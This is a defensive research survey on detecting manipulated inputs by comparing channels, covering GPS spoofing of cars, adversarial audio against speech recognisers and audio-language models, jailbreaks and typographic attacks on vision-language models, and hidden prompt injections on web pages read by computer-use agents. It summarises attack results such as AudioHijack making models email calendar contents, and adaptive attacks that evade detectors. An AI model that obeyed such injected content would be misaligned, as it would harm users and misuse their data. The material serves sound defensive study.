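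Sensor fusion usually kept this attacker from forcing the car off the road. The researchers searched for the largest deviation that false GPS data could cause within ten seconds. In an artificial drive without sensor noise, it never exceeded 8 centimetres, because the LiDAR position corrected the estimate five times between GPS fixes. In a real recorded drive, the largest deviation stayed below the 0.9 metres needed to leave the road in 76% of the ten-second periods, but in 14% it exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially.

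The researchers call this the *take-over effect*. It occurs when the filter's estimate and the LiDAR matching are both uncertain. In one dimension, a Kalman filter moves its estimate a fraction *P*/(*P* + *R*) of the way towards a position fix, where *P* is the variance of the estimate and *R* that of the fix. If the fix has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and the estimate one of 0.1 metres, the filter moves 10% of the way. If the estimate's standard deviation rises to 0.3 metres, it moves 50% of the way. A few such steps can take the estimate so far from the true position that the accurate LiDAR position fails the chi-square test, so the filter rejects the LiDAR data and follows the false GPS.

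An attacker can't predict these periods but can wait for one. The researchers tested the attack by replaying sensor data from six recorded drives rather than spoofing a moving car by radio. With up to two minutes per attempt, attacks using the best settings for each drive took the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the wrong lane in at least 91.3%. When the researchers had to choose the settings beforehand, the average success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. Spoofing is imprecise in practice, but simulating that imprecision changed the success rates by less than 4%.

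### What later defences achieved

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, added a channel that the fusion software didn't use. Their defence, LD³, finds the car's position within its lane from the painted lines in the camera image. It compares this with the lane position implied by the fused estimate and applies a cumulative-sum test to the difference. If GPS spoofing shifts the fused estimate too far right, the car steers left, and the camera shows it approaching the left-hand line.

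LD³ detected every attack in 562 attack traces, with no false alarms. It caught them before the car touched a lane line, at an average deviation of less than half a metre. In honest driving the two positions never differed by more than 0.6 metres, which left a clear gap in which to set the threshold. But the traces came from only four recorded drives, and the researchers chose the test's settings on the same data, so the zero false alarm rate is less certain. LD³ also detected every attack without false alarms on a separate night-time drive of about 25 kilometres, in which the attack effects were simulated.

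The researchers compared LD³ with SAVIOR, a method that predicts a vehicle's motion from its steering and speed commands. SAVIOR had worked on drones, where the attacks caused deviations of around 50 metres, but in cars it did only slightly better than guessing. An independent channel doesn't help if its errors are larger than the deviation it has to detect. On one winding route, SAVIOR's motion model was wrong by an average of 1.1 metres after one second, which is more than enough to hide an attack that needs a deviation of less than a metre.

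Even when an attacker knew exactly how LD³ worked and kept the disagreement below the alarm threshold, the car never deviated far enough for the attack to succeed. But the researchers did not consider an attacker who falsifies the satellite position and the lane detection together. LD³ also needs lane markings, which are often missing at junctions. Only 0.8% of the 1,813 starting points for attacks in the recorded drives led to a success where there were no markings. That figure depends on attackers being unable to choose where the take-over effect occurs.

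Other defences use similar evidence. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also compares the lane position seen by a camera with the position on a detailed map. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes comparing manoeuvres instead of coordinates, by checking whether the movement implied by the satellite data matches what the car's cameras and other sensors detect. This could expose a false turn that a distance check would tolerate. It would probably be less effective against a gradual shift of half a metre, because the car appears to be driving straight ahead in both channels.

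## Audio against transcripts and other evidence of what was said

A voice assistant usually has only one recording of what someone said, so most published checks on speech compare several transcripts of it. This can reveal a transcription error but not a fake recording, because a faked voice that clearly says "open the door" produces much the same transcript every time. Detecting the fake requires a second channel, such as a camera pointed at the speaker's lips.

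### How one sound gets two readings

A speech recogniser turns short frames of a recording into numbers and uses them to estimate which words were spoken. People don't hear speech this way, so a change that greatly affects the numbers may be barely audible. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an attacker who had full knowledge of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser. The attacker could make it output a chosen phrase every time by adding a perturbation about 45 decibels quieter than the speech. By comparison, the background noise in a quiet room is only about 31 decibels quieter than a person talking.

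A perturbation computed for one recogniser often fails on another. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't". The attacked version of DeepSpeech transcribed this as "A sight for sore eyes", the attacker's phrase. Google's and Amazon's recognisers both transcribed it correctly. The next version of DeepSpeech produced "I wish you live", which is wrong but isn't what the attacker wanted.

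### Comparing several recognisers

Zeng and colleagues turned this into a detector called MVP-EARS, which works in three steps:

1. The recogniser under protection and one or more others transcribe the same recording.
2. Software converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that words which sound alike count as similar. It then scores how closely each of the other transcripts matches the protected recogniser's.
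3. A classifier uses the scores to decide whether to raise an alarm.

The researchers tested the detector on 2,400 honest recordings and 2,400 manipulated ones, made with two attack methods of the time. With three extra recognisers, it was right 99.88% of the time, which works out at one false alarm and five misses. Both error rates fell slightly as the researchers added recognisers, even though more recognisers could have meant more disagreement about honest speech. The extra recognisers have to be accurate. With Kaldi, which transcribed the honest recordings poorly, the detector was right less than 80% of the time.

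Accuracy was 99.56% even when the only extra recogniser was the next version of DeepSpeech. The two versions share an architecture, so accuracy was probably high more because the 2018 attacks were fragile than because the recognisers were independent.

Zeng and colleagues knew of no systematic way to fool several recognisers at once, but they expected one to appear, so they simulated the similarity scores that such attacks would produce. A detector trained only on real attacks caught between 30% and 65% of simulated attacks that fooled three of the four recognisers. Training on the simulated attacks reduced the miss rate to about 2% but raised the false alarm rate from 0.04% to 3.47%, or about one false alarm a day for a household that gives 30 commands a day. Training doesn't help if an attack fools all four recognisers, because their transcripts then agree.

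Later attacks came closer to this. Hussain and colleagues describe Devil's Whisper, which hid commands in music and worked on Google, Microsoft and Amazon assistants without access to their internals. It succeeded with 98% of the commands tested. This makes the 2018 result a poor guide to current attacks, though it doesn't prove that a single recording could fool all the assistants at once.

The check can also fail if the attacker's phrase is close to what the speaker said, as in the earlier example where "not" becomes "now".

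### Comparing the whole with a part

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a check that needs only one recogniser. The recogniser transcribes the whole recording and, separately, its first half. The check then compares the transcript of the half with the beginning of the full transcript. For an unmodified recording of "then good bye said the rats and they went home", the first half gave "then good bye said the raps", which is nearly the same. For a manipulated recording that the recogniser transcribed as "this is an adversarial example", the first half gave "thes on adequate", because half of the perturbed recording wasn't enough to produce the beginning of the false transcript.

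Yang and colleagues measured detection by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the check gives a random manipulated recording a higher suspicion score than a random unmanipulated one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect check gives 1. Their check scored about 0.93 on two sets of recordings. When the attacker prepared for a cut at the halfway point, the score fell to 0.61, but cutting at a random point raised it to 0.89. They concluded that the random version was robust.

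*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports an attack on the random version of the check that fooled both the check and the recogniser every time. The median perturbation had to grow only from 41 to 46 units, on a scale of 65,536. The researchers had suspected a flaw in the original tests because those attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion, although enough noise should fool any recogniser.

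### Comparing transcripts before and after altering the sound

WaveGuard also uses one recogniser, but it alters the recording instead of cutting it. It flags the recording if the character error rate between the transcripts made before and after the alteration is too high. The idea is that a small alteration barely changes the transcript of a genuine recording but disrupts the carefully computed perturbation in a manipulated one.

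Hussain and colleagues tried five alterations. Three are simple: lowering and restoring the sample rate, rounding the sound values, and filtering out high and low frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compressed description of speech. One uses a *mel spectrogram*, which records the loudness of each frequency band over time, and the other uses *linear predictive coding*, a mathematical model of the human vocal tract.

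Against attackers who didn't know about the check, all five classified 95% to 100% of recordings correctly when the attack aimed for a particular phrase, and 83% to 92% when it only garbled the transcript. The researchers then tested an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the check and designs the manipulation to pass it. They gradually raised the limit on how loud the perturbation could be. Half the recordings had not been manipulated, so guessing would score 50%.

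| Alteration | Attacker unaware of the check | Adaptive attacker, low limit | Adaptive attacker, double the limit | Adaptive attacker, eight times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample rate | 100% | 50% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | 84% | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | 72.5% | 50% |

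The adaptive attacker beat the simple alterations so thoroughly that manipulated recordings gave more consistent transcripts than unmanipulated ones. To defeat the two speech-based alterations, the attacker needed perturbations more than 25 times larger than for an undefended recogniser. These were only about 15 to 17 decibels quieter than the speech, so a listener would hear them clearly. But this protects the user only if someone is listening, and there may be no listener when an agent processes recordings by itself.

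### Lips and body vibrations

All three checks look for a misreading of one channel. Other researchers have added evidence from the speaker's body.

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) compared sound with video of the speaker's mouth. They used a synchronisation score, which measures how closely the sound correlates with the mouth's movements, to detect attacks on two recognisers that take in both sound and video. Adversarial noise lowers this score. The score doesn't identify the words spoken, and lips reveal only some of what a person says. For example, "pat" and "bat" look almost the same.

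*Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) describes VAuth, a system that puts a motion sensor in glasses, earphones or a necklace and compares the vibrations of the wearer's body with the sound that reaches the assistant's microphone. If a loudspeaker plays a command while the wearer is silent, the sound has no matching vibration. In tests with 18 people and 30 commands, VAuth made false matches less than 0.1% of the time. A false match here is a miss, because the assistant would accept a command that its owner hadn't spoken.

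VAuth can therefore catch a clear recording of a fake command, which would pass any comparison of transcripts, but the owner has to wear a sensor. Neither method helps much with a file that a user uploads or an agent downloads. An audio file has no record of the speaker's lips or body, and in a video file, whoever altered the sound could have altered the picture too.

### Models that act on sound directly

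Older voice assistants transcribed speech and passed the text to a language model, so there was always a transcript to check. An *audio-language model* takes in the sound directly, along with any text, and may respond or call a tool without producing a transcript.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested 13 large audio-language models with an attack called AudioHijack. The attacker knows the model's internals and can alter a recording that the user asks about, but can't see or change the user's request. The attack's average success rate ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour.

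The researchers tested tool misuse on three models. The attacks made them run a web search chosen by the attacker or download a file in 78% to 100% of attempts. A two-step attack, in which the model read the user's calendar and then emailed the contents, succeeded 95%, 83% and 59% of the time. The lowest rate was for Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email. Attacks prepared on local models also caused tool misuse in commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, in 41% to 65% of attempts. In the 41% case, the local and commercial systems used different language models but the same audio encoder, a shared dependence that product names can hide.

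Chen and colleagues then tried five defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warn the model in its prompt, with examples of attacks | Attack success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour |
| Ask the model whether its response fits the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with a 4% false alarm rate |
| Hide part of the audio and compare the model's output probabilities | AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
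| Alter the sound, as in WaveGuard, and compare the output probabilities | AUC below 0.6 |
| Measure how much attention the model gives the audio and how much it gives the user's request | Caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of alarms were correct |

The WaveGuard result comes from a modified version of the original design. An audio-language model's output isn't a transcript, so Chen and colleagues had to replace the character error rate with a comparison of probabilities, which they found unstable. They also suspect that WaveGuard's alterations failed to remove the perturbation. AudioHijack disguises the perturbation as an echo, and the alterations were built to disrupt a different kind of noise.

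The hidden-audio check did better than guessing but made too many errors for practical use. With the threshold set so that the false alarm and miss rates were equal, both were between 21% and 36%.

Only the attention check worked well. It detects attacks by how they draw the model's attention away from the user's request and towards the audio. An attacker who knew this could weaken the effect while lowering the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points, and the check then caught 69% of attacks. The check examines the internals of one model, so it isn't a cross-check, and anyone using it needs access to those internals.

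### Why the transcript can look harmless

Chen and colleagues didn't test an independent recogniser, the obvious way to restore the missing transcript, and there is reason to doubt that one would be enough. A recogniser is designed to find words and discard other sound. An audio-language model also uses that other sound to identify music, background noise or a tone of voice, so an attacker can influence it through parts of the audio that don't correspond to any words. AudioHijack worked in music and everyday sounds as well as in speech, and a transcript of a piano piece would contain nothing suspicious.

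In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), five listeners each heard 66 manipulated clips of everyday phrases, without being told what to expect, and identified the phrase correctly all 330 times. In a separate evaluation of three models, people judged 78% of the responses to such clips harmful. The attacker had full access to the models, and the clips may have sounded noticeably distorted even though the words were clear. The study didn't test standalone speech recognisers. If they transcribed the same words the listeners heard, a filter that searches the transcript for dangerous requests would find only an everyday phrase, such as a question about the weather.

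Comparing a harmless transcript with what the model did could still expose the attack. One way to do this is to ask the model whether its response fits the request, though this relies on the model that the attacker has already misled. This check caught openly malicious behaviour more often than refusals, probably because a polite refusal looks like a normal answer to the user's question.

### Simple alterations and attackers who expect them

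Altering the sound can also disrupt an attack, without any comparison or alarm. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues tried this on the model Qwen2-Audio in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (July 2025). They used noise that made the model output "Hey Qwen", as if someone had spoken its wake phrase. Without a defence, the attack worked every time, both with the original sound file and with a version played through a laptop's speaker and recorded on a phone.

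- Changing the sample rate by 20% stopped the phone recording completely but had no effect on the original file. Larger changes stopped both.
- Noise reduction at full strength stopped the phone recording, but the original file still worked 70% of the time. At three-quarters strength or less, noise reduction stopped neither.
- Compressing the sound with EnCodec, a neural network that encodes audio, stopped the phone recording at all five settings. It stopped the original file at four of them, and at the lightest setting the attack worked half the time.

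These results are encouraging for such easy-to-apply defences, but they come from one model and one target phrase. Other attacks have been harder to disrupt. The harmless-sounding clips in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* still worked after a common form of compression and moderate added noise, although a lower sample rate and MP3 compression weakened them considerably on some models.

Sadasivan and colleagues didn't test attackers who prepared for these three defences, but they expect such attackers to get through, because shifting the sound in time stopped only the attacks that hadn't been prepared for shifts. Preparing for time shifts, background noise and missing frequencies together also raised the success rate of noise played through the air from zero, with no allowance for distortion, to 100%.

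## Images against text in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Most checks for these models compare a picture with a model's description of that picture, so they use only one channel.

### Scoring a picture against a description

Many of these checks use CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and sentences into embeddings in a shared space. CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026, *Not What You Asked For*). Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowered it for mismatched pairs. A program can classify a picture by scoring it against sentences such as "a photo of a cup" and "a photo of a bottle" and choosing the sentence with the highest score.

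A matching image and text may score far below 1. In Iranmanesh and Liu's simulation of a household robot, the object the robot had to fetch scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.28 separated the two groups, which were only 0.03 apart.

The simplest check scores a model's caption against the picture and raises an alarm if the score is low. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) found in *MirrorCheck* that this check was right only 51% to 62% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. They point out that image-text models tend to treat a sentence as a bag of words and handle positions and verbs badly. The attacks themselves probably also make the check less accurate. At least one moves the image's embedding towards that of a picture the attacker chose, so a similar encoder would give the false caption a high score.

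### Finding the odd channel out

With three real channels, a network can learn to recognise which one disagrees with the other two. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* that ordinary fusion can fail when one channel is manipulated, even if the other two are accurate. They used the KITTI driving recordings and fused a camera image with two depth maps, one from LiDAR and one from stereo cameras. Perturbing the camera image reduced average precision for cars from 93.5% to 14.3%, and perturbing either depth map reduced it to less than 4%.

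The defence adds a network that compares the three channels' features and estimates four probabilities, one for each channel being the odd one out and one for all three agreeing. The system also combines the features four times, once with all three channels and three times with a different channel left out. It then averages the four combinations, weighted by the probabilities. If the network is 90% sure that the LiDAR data is false, the combination without LiDAR gets 90% of the weight. Precision for cars stayed between 85% and 90% under attack, even though the attacker knew how the defence worked.

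| Task | Channels | Unmanipulated inputs recognised | Manipulated channel identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting road users | Camera, LiDAR depth, stereo depth | 96.2% | 93.5% to 98.2% |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | Video, sound, text | 94.8% | 86.4% to 95.3% |
| Recognising actions in a kitchen | Video, motion, sound | 66.8% | 73.4% to 88.6% |

The kitchen result amounts to a false alarm rate of 33%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen channels carrying more complementary information, which leaves less overlap to compare. The false alarms did little damage because the system responded only by giving one channel less weight. Its accuracy on unmanipulated kitchen videos was no worse than with ordinary fusion.

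The method assumes that only one channel is false. In the driving test, the researchers perturbed the camera image and the stereo depth map separately. But both come from cameras, so a pattern in the scene might affect them together.

### Checking one image with two models

*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2024) introduced Multi-Shield, which uses CLIP to check an image classifier. CLIP scores the image against a sentence for each possible label. If the classifier labels the image "parrot", Multi-Shield returns that label only when the parrot sentence scores highest, and otherwise it abstains.

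The table gives the share of manipulated images that the system either labelled correctly or declined to label. "Hardened" classifiers were trained on manipulated images.

| Images and classifier | Without the check | With the check, attacker unaware of it | With the check, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary classifier | 0% | 92% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, five hardened classifiers | 52% to 67% | 88% to 93% | 55% to 70% |
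| ImageNet, four hardened classifiers | 10% to 27% | 88% to 89% | 17% to 33% |

Attackers who targeted CLIP alone fooled it every time, so the protection came from having to fool two models with one image. Attackers who knew about the check usually fooled both. Against these attackers, the system with the ordinary classifier abstained on only 0.4% of manipulated images, so it failed to flag nearly all the successful attacks.

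On four other image collections, informed attackers did best against a classifier built as a vision transformer. On STL-10, a set of images of everyday objects and animals, the system resisted 17% of attacks on that classifier and 51% to 61% of attacks on two classifiers of an older design. CLIP's image encoder is often a vision transformer too, so similar models may again have shared weaknesses. However, three classifiers are too few to establish the cause.

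### Regenerating the image

MirrorCheck, proposed by Fares and colleagues, compares two images rather than comparing an image directly with text. The protected model captions the input image, an image generator draws a new picture from the caption, and the software compares the two pictures' embeddings. If an attacker has made the model describe a dog as a fire hydrant, the new picture will show a hydrant and the similarity should be low.

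In tests on 1,000 clean and 1,000 manipulated images, the method was right up to 99% of the time for some models, but only about two-thirds of the time for MiniGPT-4. Each check took about 15 seconds. Generating the picture in fewer steps reduced this to 1.2 seconds, with a small loss of accuracy.

A second version, designed to resist attackers who know the check, chooses the image generator and the encoders at random and slightly alters the encoders each time. With ten encoders, it was right about 99% of the time against such an attacker. But that test used only ten pairs of images and targets, on a model for which the check already worked well. Even a check that caught all ten attacks could have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

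### Running the cheap test first

Most images are honest, so running an expensive check on all of them wastes time. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, use three stages:

1. The software makes ten altered copies of the image, using crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. If their embeddings are similar enough to the original's, the image passes.
2. Otherwise, the model describes the original and every copy. If the descriptions agree, its answer about the original stands.
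3. If they don't, a larger language model combines the descriptions, keeping the details that recur and dropping those that appear only once or twice.

Across three models and three kinds of attack, VALD caught 91% to 99.9% of manipulated images and passed 93% to 96% of clean ones. Captioning an image took 1.8 seconds without VALD, 1.9 seconds if the image passed the first stage, and 22.9 seconds if it went through all three stages. If 5% of images need all three, the average is about 3 seconds. A false alarm delays the answer, but the user still gets one.

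One attack was designed to survive cropping, and a version of VALD that used only crops gave no protection against it. The captions' similarity to human descriptions was 0.36 with or without the defence. The mixture of alterations raised it to 0.67, close to the 0.72 for clean images. An attacker who prepared for the whole mixture would probably do better, as attackers did against WaveGuard's alterations to sound.

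Repeated descriptions of one image can also share a mistake. Kadvil and colleagues added heavy noise to copies of a picture of two motorcycles. The model described three motorcycles in most of the copies, so the final caption included three.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, detect manipulated images by measuring their similarity to many unrelated phrases. The pattern of these similarities may be unusual even when the image's similarity to the false label is normal. Their detector summarises the pattern in 43 numbers and takes about 30 milliseconds per image. Its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.999 when they trained and tested it on the same kind of attack. Against attacks that took the detector into account, its average AUC fell to 0.79 on one set of images and 0.84 on another.

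### Comparing predictions inside the model

FlowGuard, from Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, looks at how the model combines its inputs. It runs the model three times: with the user's question alone, with the image and a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and with the question and image together. Each run gives a probability for every possible first token, which is a word or part of one. FlowGuard then calculates four measures:

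- how far the combined prediction is from the text-only prediction
- how far it is from the image-only prediction
- how closely the text-only and image-only predictions agree
- how much uncertainty disappears when the model has both inputs

The last measure is

*S* = (*H*ₜ + *H*ᵥ)/2 − *H*ₜᵥ,

where *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the text-only, image-only and combined predictions. If the model is split evenly between two words with either input alone, both entropies are 1 bit. If it is 90% sure of one word with both inputs, the combined entropy is 0.47 bits and *S* is 0.53. A negative *S* means that combining the inputs made the model less certain.

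The researchers trained an anomaly detector on these four numbers from 10,000 unmanipulated pairs of images and questions. They tested it on *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model produce content its developers have prohibited. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack that was most successful without a defence worked 96% of the time. With FlowGuard, that attack worked 8.7% of the time, and no attack worked more than 14.2% of the time. The false alarm rate was 2.4% and the check took 1.3 seconds.

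Agreement between the image and the text was a poor signal. On one set of jailbreaks, the agreement measure alone had an AUC of about 0.32, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the attacks looked more consistent than benign inputs. The uncertainty measure alone had an AUC above 0.88.

Yeon and colleagues also tested an attacker who tried to keep all four measures close to their honest averages. As the attacker gave this goal more weight, the jailbreak's success rate before any blocking fell from 94.5% to 6.8%, and detection fell to chance only at the heaviest weighting. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot have both stealth and success. An intermediate setting is less reassuring, because the jailbreak worked 42% of the time and the AUC was 0.78. Some of those jailbreaks probably passed the check, but the published averages don't show how many.

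### Misread images and deceptive images

Most of these checks target images that an attacker has altered so that a model misreads them. A person would still see the dog where the model reports a hydrant, and another reading may expose the mistake. But comparing an image with its extracted text can't detect legible text that is false or hostile, because the two agree. If a sign in a photograph falsely states that a shop is closed, a person, a vision-language model and a text-recognition program will all read the same words.

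A false label can also override what the rest of the picture shows. *QuISE* (2026) traces this finding to Goh and colleagues' 2021 work on CLIP, and notes that text in an image can also act as an instruction. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the effect on their simulated robot by adding a printed label naming the object it had to fetch. They used 59 episodes in which the robot, without the label, completed the task or failed only at the final placement. With the label, it picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them. It usually took the label itself, but three times it took a knife in front of the label.

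No threshold could have prevented this because the label scored in the same range as the real object. The robot's original object detector doesn't use a shared image-text space, and printed labels don't fool it. The researchers had added CLIP to represent newer robots, and their software discarded the detector's answer whenever CLIP's score passed 0.28, so it never compared the two conflicting readings.

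*Dyslexify* (2025) describes a repair that switches off the parts of CLIP's image encoder that pass on written text. The repair improved accuracy on images with misleading labels by up to 22% and reduced it on ordinary images by less than 1%. It suits a system that only has to recognise objects, but an agent that reads forms or screens needs the text.

FlowGuard cut the success rate of a jailbreak that writes the prohibited request legibly inside the image from 84% to 7.2%. It looks for unusual effects on the model's answer, so it can work even when the model reads the image correctly. The result may not extend to ordinary false text, such as a wrong price on a label, which might have no such effect.

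### Instructions without words

Some hostile images contain no text to extract. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* reports that its security team arranged simple pictures into visual puzzles, which models solved and treated as instructions. One puzzle led a model to write a short program, and others produced commands to read or delete a file. A filter that searches the image's extracted text for commands finds nothing, and so does a comparison based on that text. Regenerating the image from a caption would probably not help either, since an accurate caption would produce similar pictures.

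NVIDIA demonstrated these attacks but gives no success rates. It recommends checking the model's output and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions.

### Honest mismatches

People often combine pictures and words that don't match. Someone may post a photograph of a flooded street with the caption "perfect beach weather", and a similarity score can't distinguish the joke from a false description. Loose captions cause the same problem. A news photograph of a parliament building may illustrate a story about taxes, with a caption that doesn't mention the building. In a filmed review, a sarcastic speaker may praise a film in a mocking tone.

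Ambiguous images cause disagreements too. Multi-Shield's accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, but by 7 to 8 points on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Many ImageNet labels are similar, such as breeds of dog, so two models are more likely to disagree about an image that nobody has manipulated.

Poor photographs are especially hard for methods that regenerate the image. Yeon and colleagues tested MirrorCheck on questions about pictures taken by blind people, which are often blurred or badly framed. It lowered the model's accuracy from 56% to 38% on these pictures, but only from 79% to 75% on ordinary photographs. FlowGuard lowered accuracy on the blind users' pictures only to 54%. False alarms matter more here because a blind user can't easily look at the picture to see whether the alarm was justified.

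A threshold set on clean images doesn't guarantee the intended false alarm rate either. Kadvil and colleagues set VALD's first stage to flag 5% of clean images, and the second stage can only clear images that the first has flagged. With one of the three models, the complete check still flagged 7% of clean images.

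## Screenshots against page structure in computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop by clicking buttons and filling in forms. It may receive a web page as a screenshot, as the DOM or as an accessibility tree. All three normally come from the same code, but they can differ, and some differences reveal manipulation.

### What the agent receives

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives Skyvern as an example of an agent that works mainly from screenshots, Browser Use as one that reads the DOM, and WebSurfer as one that relies on the accessibility tree. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, also describe hybrids, which pair structured text with a screenshot taken at the same moment. To click, some agents name the element they want, while others give a position on the screen.

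A screenshot preserves the layout, but the model has to work out where each button is. The DOM lists every element, but *Building Browser Agents* (2025) finds it impractical for most real pages because nested containers and styling code bury the useful parts. The accessibility tree is much shorter. For example, the tree in *TimeWarp* (2026) reduces a link on an old Wikipedia page to its role, its name and the words "clickable, visible". But the tree depends on the labels developers give their pages, and many sites don't fully meet accessibility guidelines. Designers therefore often combine it with screenshots, mainly to fill these gaps rather than to detect attacks.

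### How the representations differ

Many differences between the screenshot and the DOM are harmless. For example, a button further down the page is in the DOM but not in the screenshot until the agent scrolls. A check that compares the whole DOM with the visible part of the page would raise a false alarm on almost every long page.

Hidden text is more suspicious. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers and found 15,387 prompt injections. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as comments and metadata. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages, 2,939 of these injections were still there, and styling hid 92% of them.

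Comparing a screenshot with the DOM could expose many of these, but not the 7,887 in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with the page. Headers appear in neither the screenshot nor the DOM, so they matter only to an agent that reads them separately. Not every hidden instruction threatens the user. Site owners wrote about 4,000 of the injections to stop AI systems from reusing their data, and about 3,000 to identify bots.

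Some detectors look for particular hiding methods, such as the prototype in *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which mainly targets transparent and very small text. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,358 injections in tiny text but only 20 that used transparency. The most common methods were matching the text to its background (2,397) and covering it with another element (1,860). *PhantomLint* (2025) argues that a detector shouldn't depend on the hiding method. Comparing the stored text with what appears on the screen meets this requirement, because successfully hidden text doesn't appear on the screen, whatever method was used.

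A font can display one character while the document stores another. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes attacks that use this mismatch, but some honest sites also use it to hide numbers from automated readers. *WebFovea* (2026), a web agent that works from screenshots, uses DOM text only to verify values it has already read from the image. It replaces each disguised character it finds with a question mark and counts the replacements. Discarding the whole passage wouldn't have worked, because on one site the disguised characters made up only 3.5% of a line but were the number the agent needed.

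Labels and overlays can mislead an agent about what a click will do. The page's author writes the accessibility labels, so a button that displays "Cancel" can have the label "Continue". An overlay is an element placed on top of another, such as a button. A screenshot normally shows the overlay, but if the overlay is transparent, the agent sees only the button, and clicking there activates the overlay instead.

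### Evidence before action

Zhang, Zheng and Yang designed a three-part system that uses these channels to decide whether an agent may act. The agent's model can propose an action, but the system doesn't count anything the model writes as evidence for that action.

- **Required facts.** Each type of action has a fixed list of facts that must hold, such as the three given earlier for a click (existence, task match and safe source). An email needs a trusted recipient, content the user intended and permission for any attachment. The researchers wrote lists for five actions: clicking, typing, opening an address, sending and extracting data.
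- **Separate verifiers.** One program reads the DOM, another recognises text in the screenshot, and a third reads the accessibility tree. When a verifier finds support for a fact, it issues a certificate that records the fact, the region of the page, the source, a confidence score, the time and a trust label.
- **The gate.** A simple program compares the certificates with the list. It allows the action only if every fact has a certificate with enough confidence and trust. If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, it asks the user. If the evidence contradicts the action, or a required source is missing, it blocks the action.

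Suppose a user asks an agent to download an invoice from a supplier's website. The page has a "Download invoice" button and, below it, an advertisement that imitates it. The model outputs a proposed click and text identifying the target as the invoice button.

1. The system looks up the three facts that a click requires.
2. The DOM verifier finds a button at that position, and text recognition reads "Download invoice" there. Both support the claim that the element exists.
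3. The label matches the user's request, which supports the second fact.
4. The button belongs to the supplier's own site, which is on the allowlist. The gate allows the click.

If the model had chosen the advertisement, steps 2 and 3 would have given the same results, because the advertiser copied the label. The DOM verifier would detect the only difference, the element's source, and the gate would block the click. If the supplier's site were missing from the allowlist, there might be no evidence against the click but too little evidence to allow it, so the gate would prompt the user.

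### Where the gate can fail

Zhang, Zheng and Yang prove a limit on how often an unsupported claim can get an action through the gate. The probability is at most

*δ*ₛ + *δ*ᵢ + Σ*ε*ₚ,

where *δ*ₛ is the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, *δ*ᵢ is the chance that a software flaw bypasses the gate, and *ε*ₚ is the chance that the verifiers wrongly certify unsupported fact *p*. If these are 1%, 0.1% and 2%, and only one fact is unsupported, the limit is 3.1%. Perfect verifiers would still leave 1.1%. When several facts are unsupported, the limit is pessimistic, because the gate would have to accept all of them rather than just one.

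Incomplete lists could be a serious weakness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to write lists for 12 new tools, it produced 46% of the 50 facts that experts had specified, or 88% under looser matching. Adversarial testing and a final expert review found the rest and took less than a minute of expert time per tool.

### What the tests found

In the main test, the researchers built 200 tasks: 60 harmless ones, 70 with injected commands and 70 meant to give the agent a false belief. When the gate used only one verifier, it let through 40% of the false-belief attacks. With all the verifiers, it let through none of the 140 unsafe actions, and all 60 harmless tasks succeeded. However, zero misses in 140 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.7%, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves.

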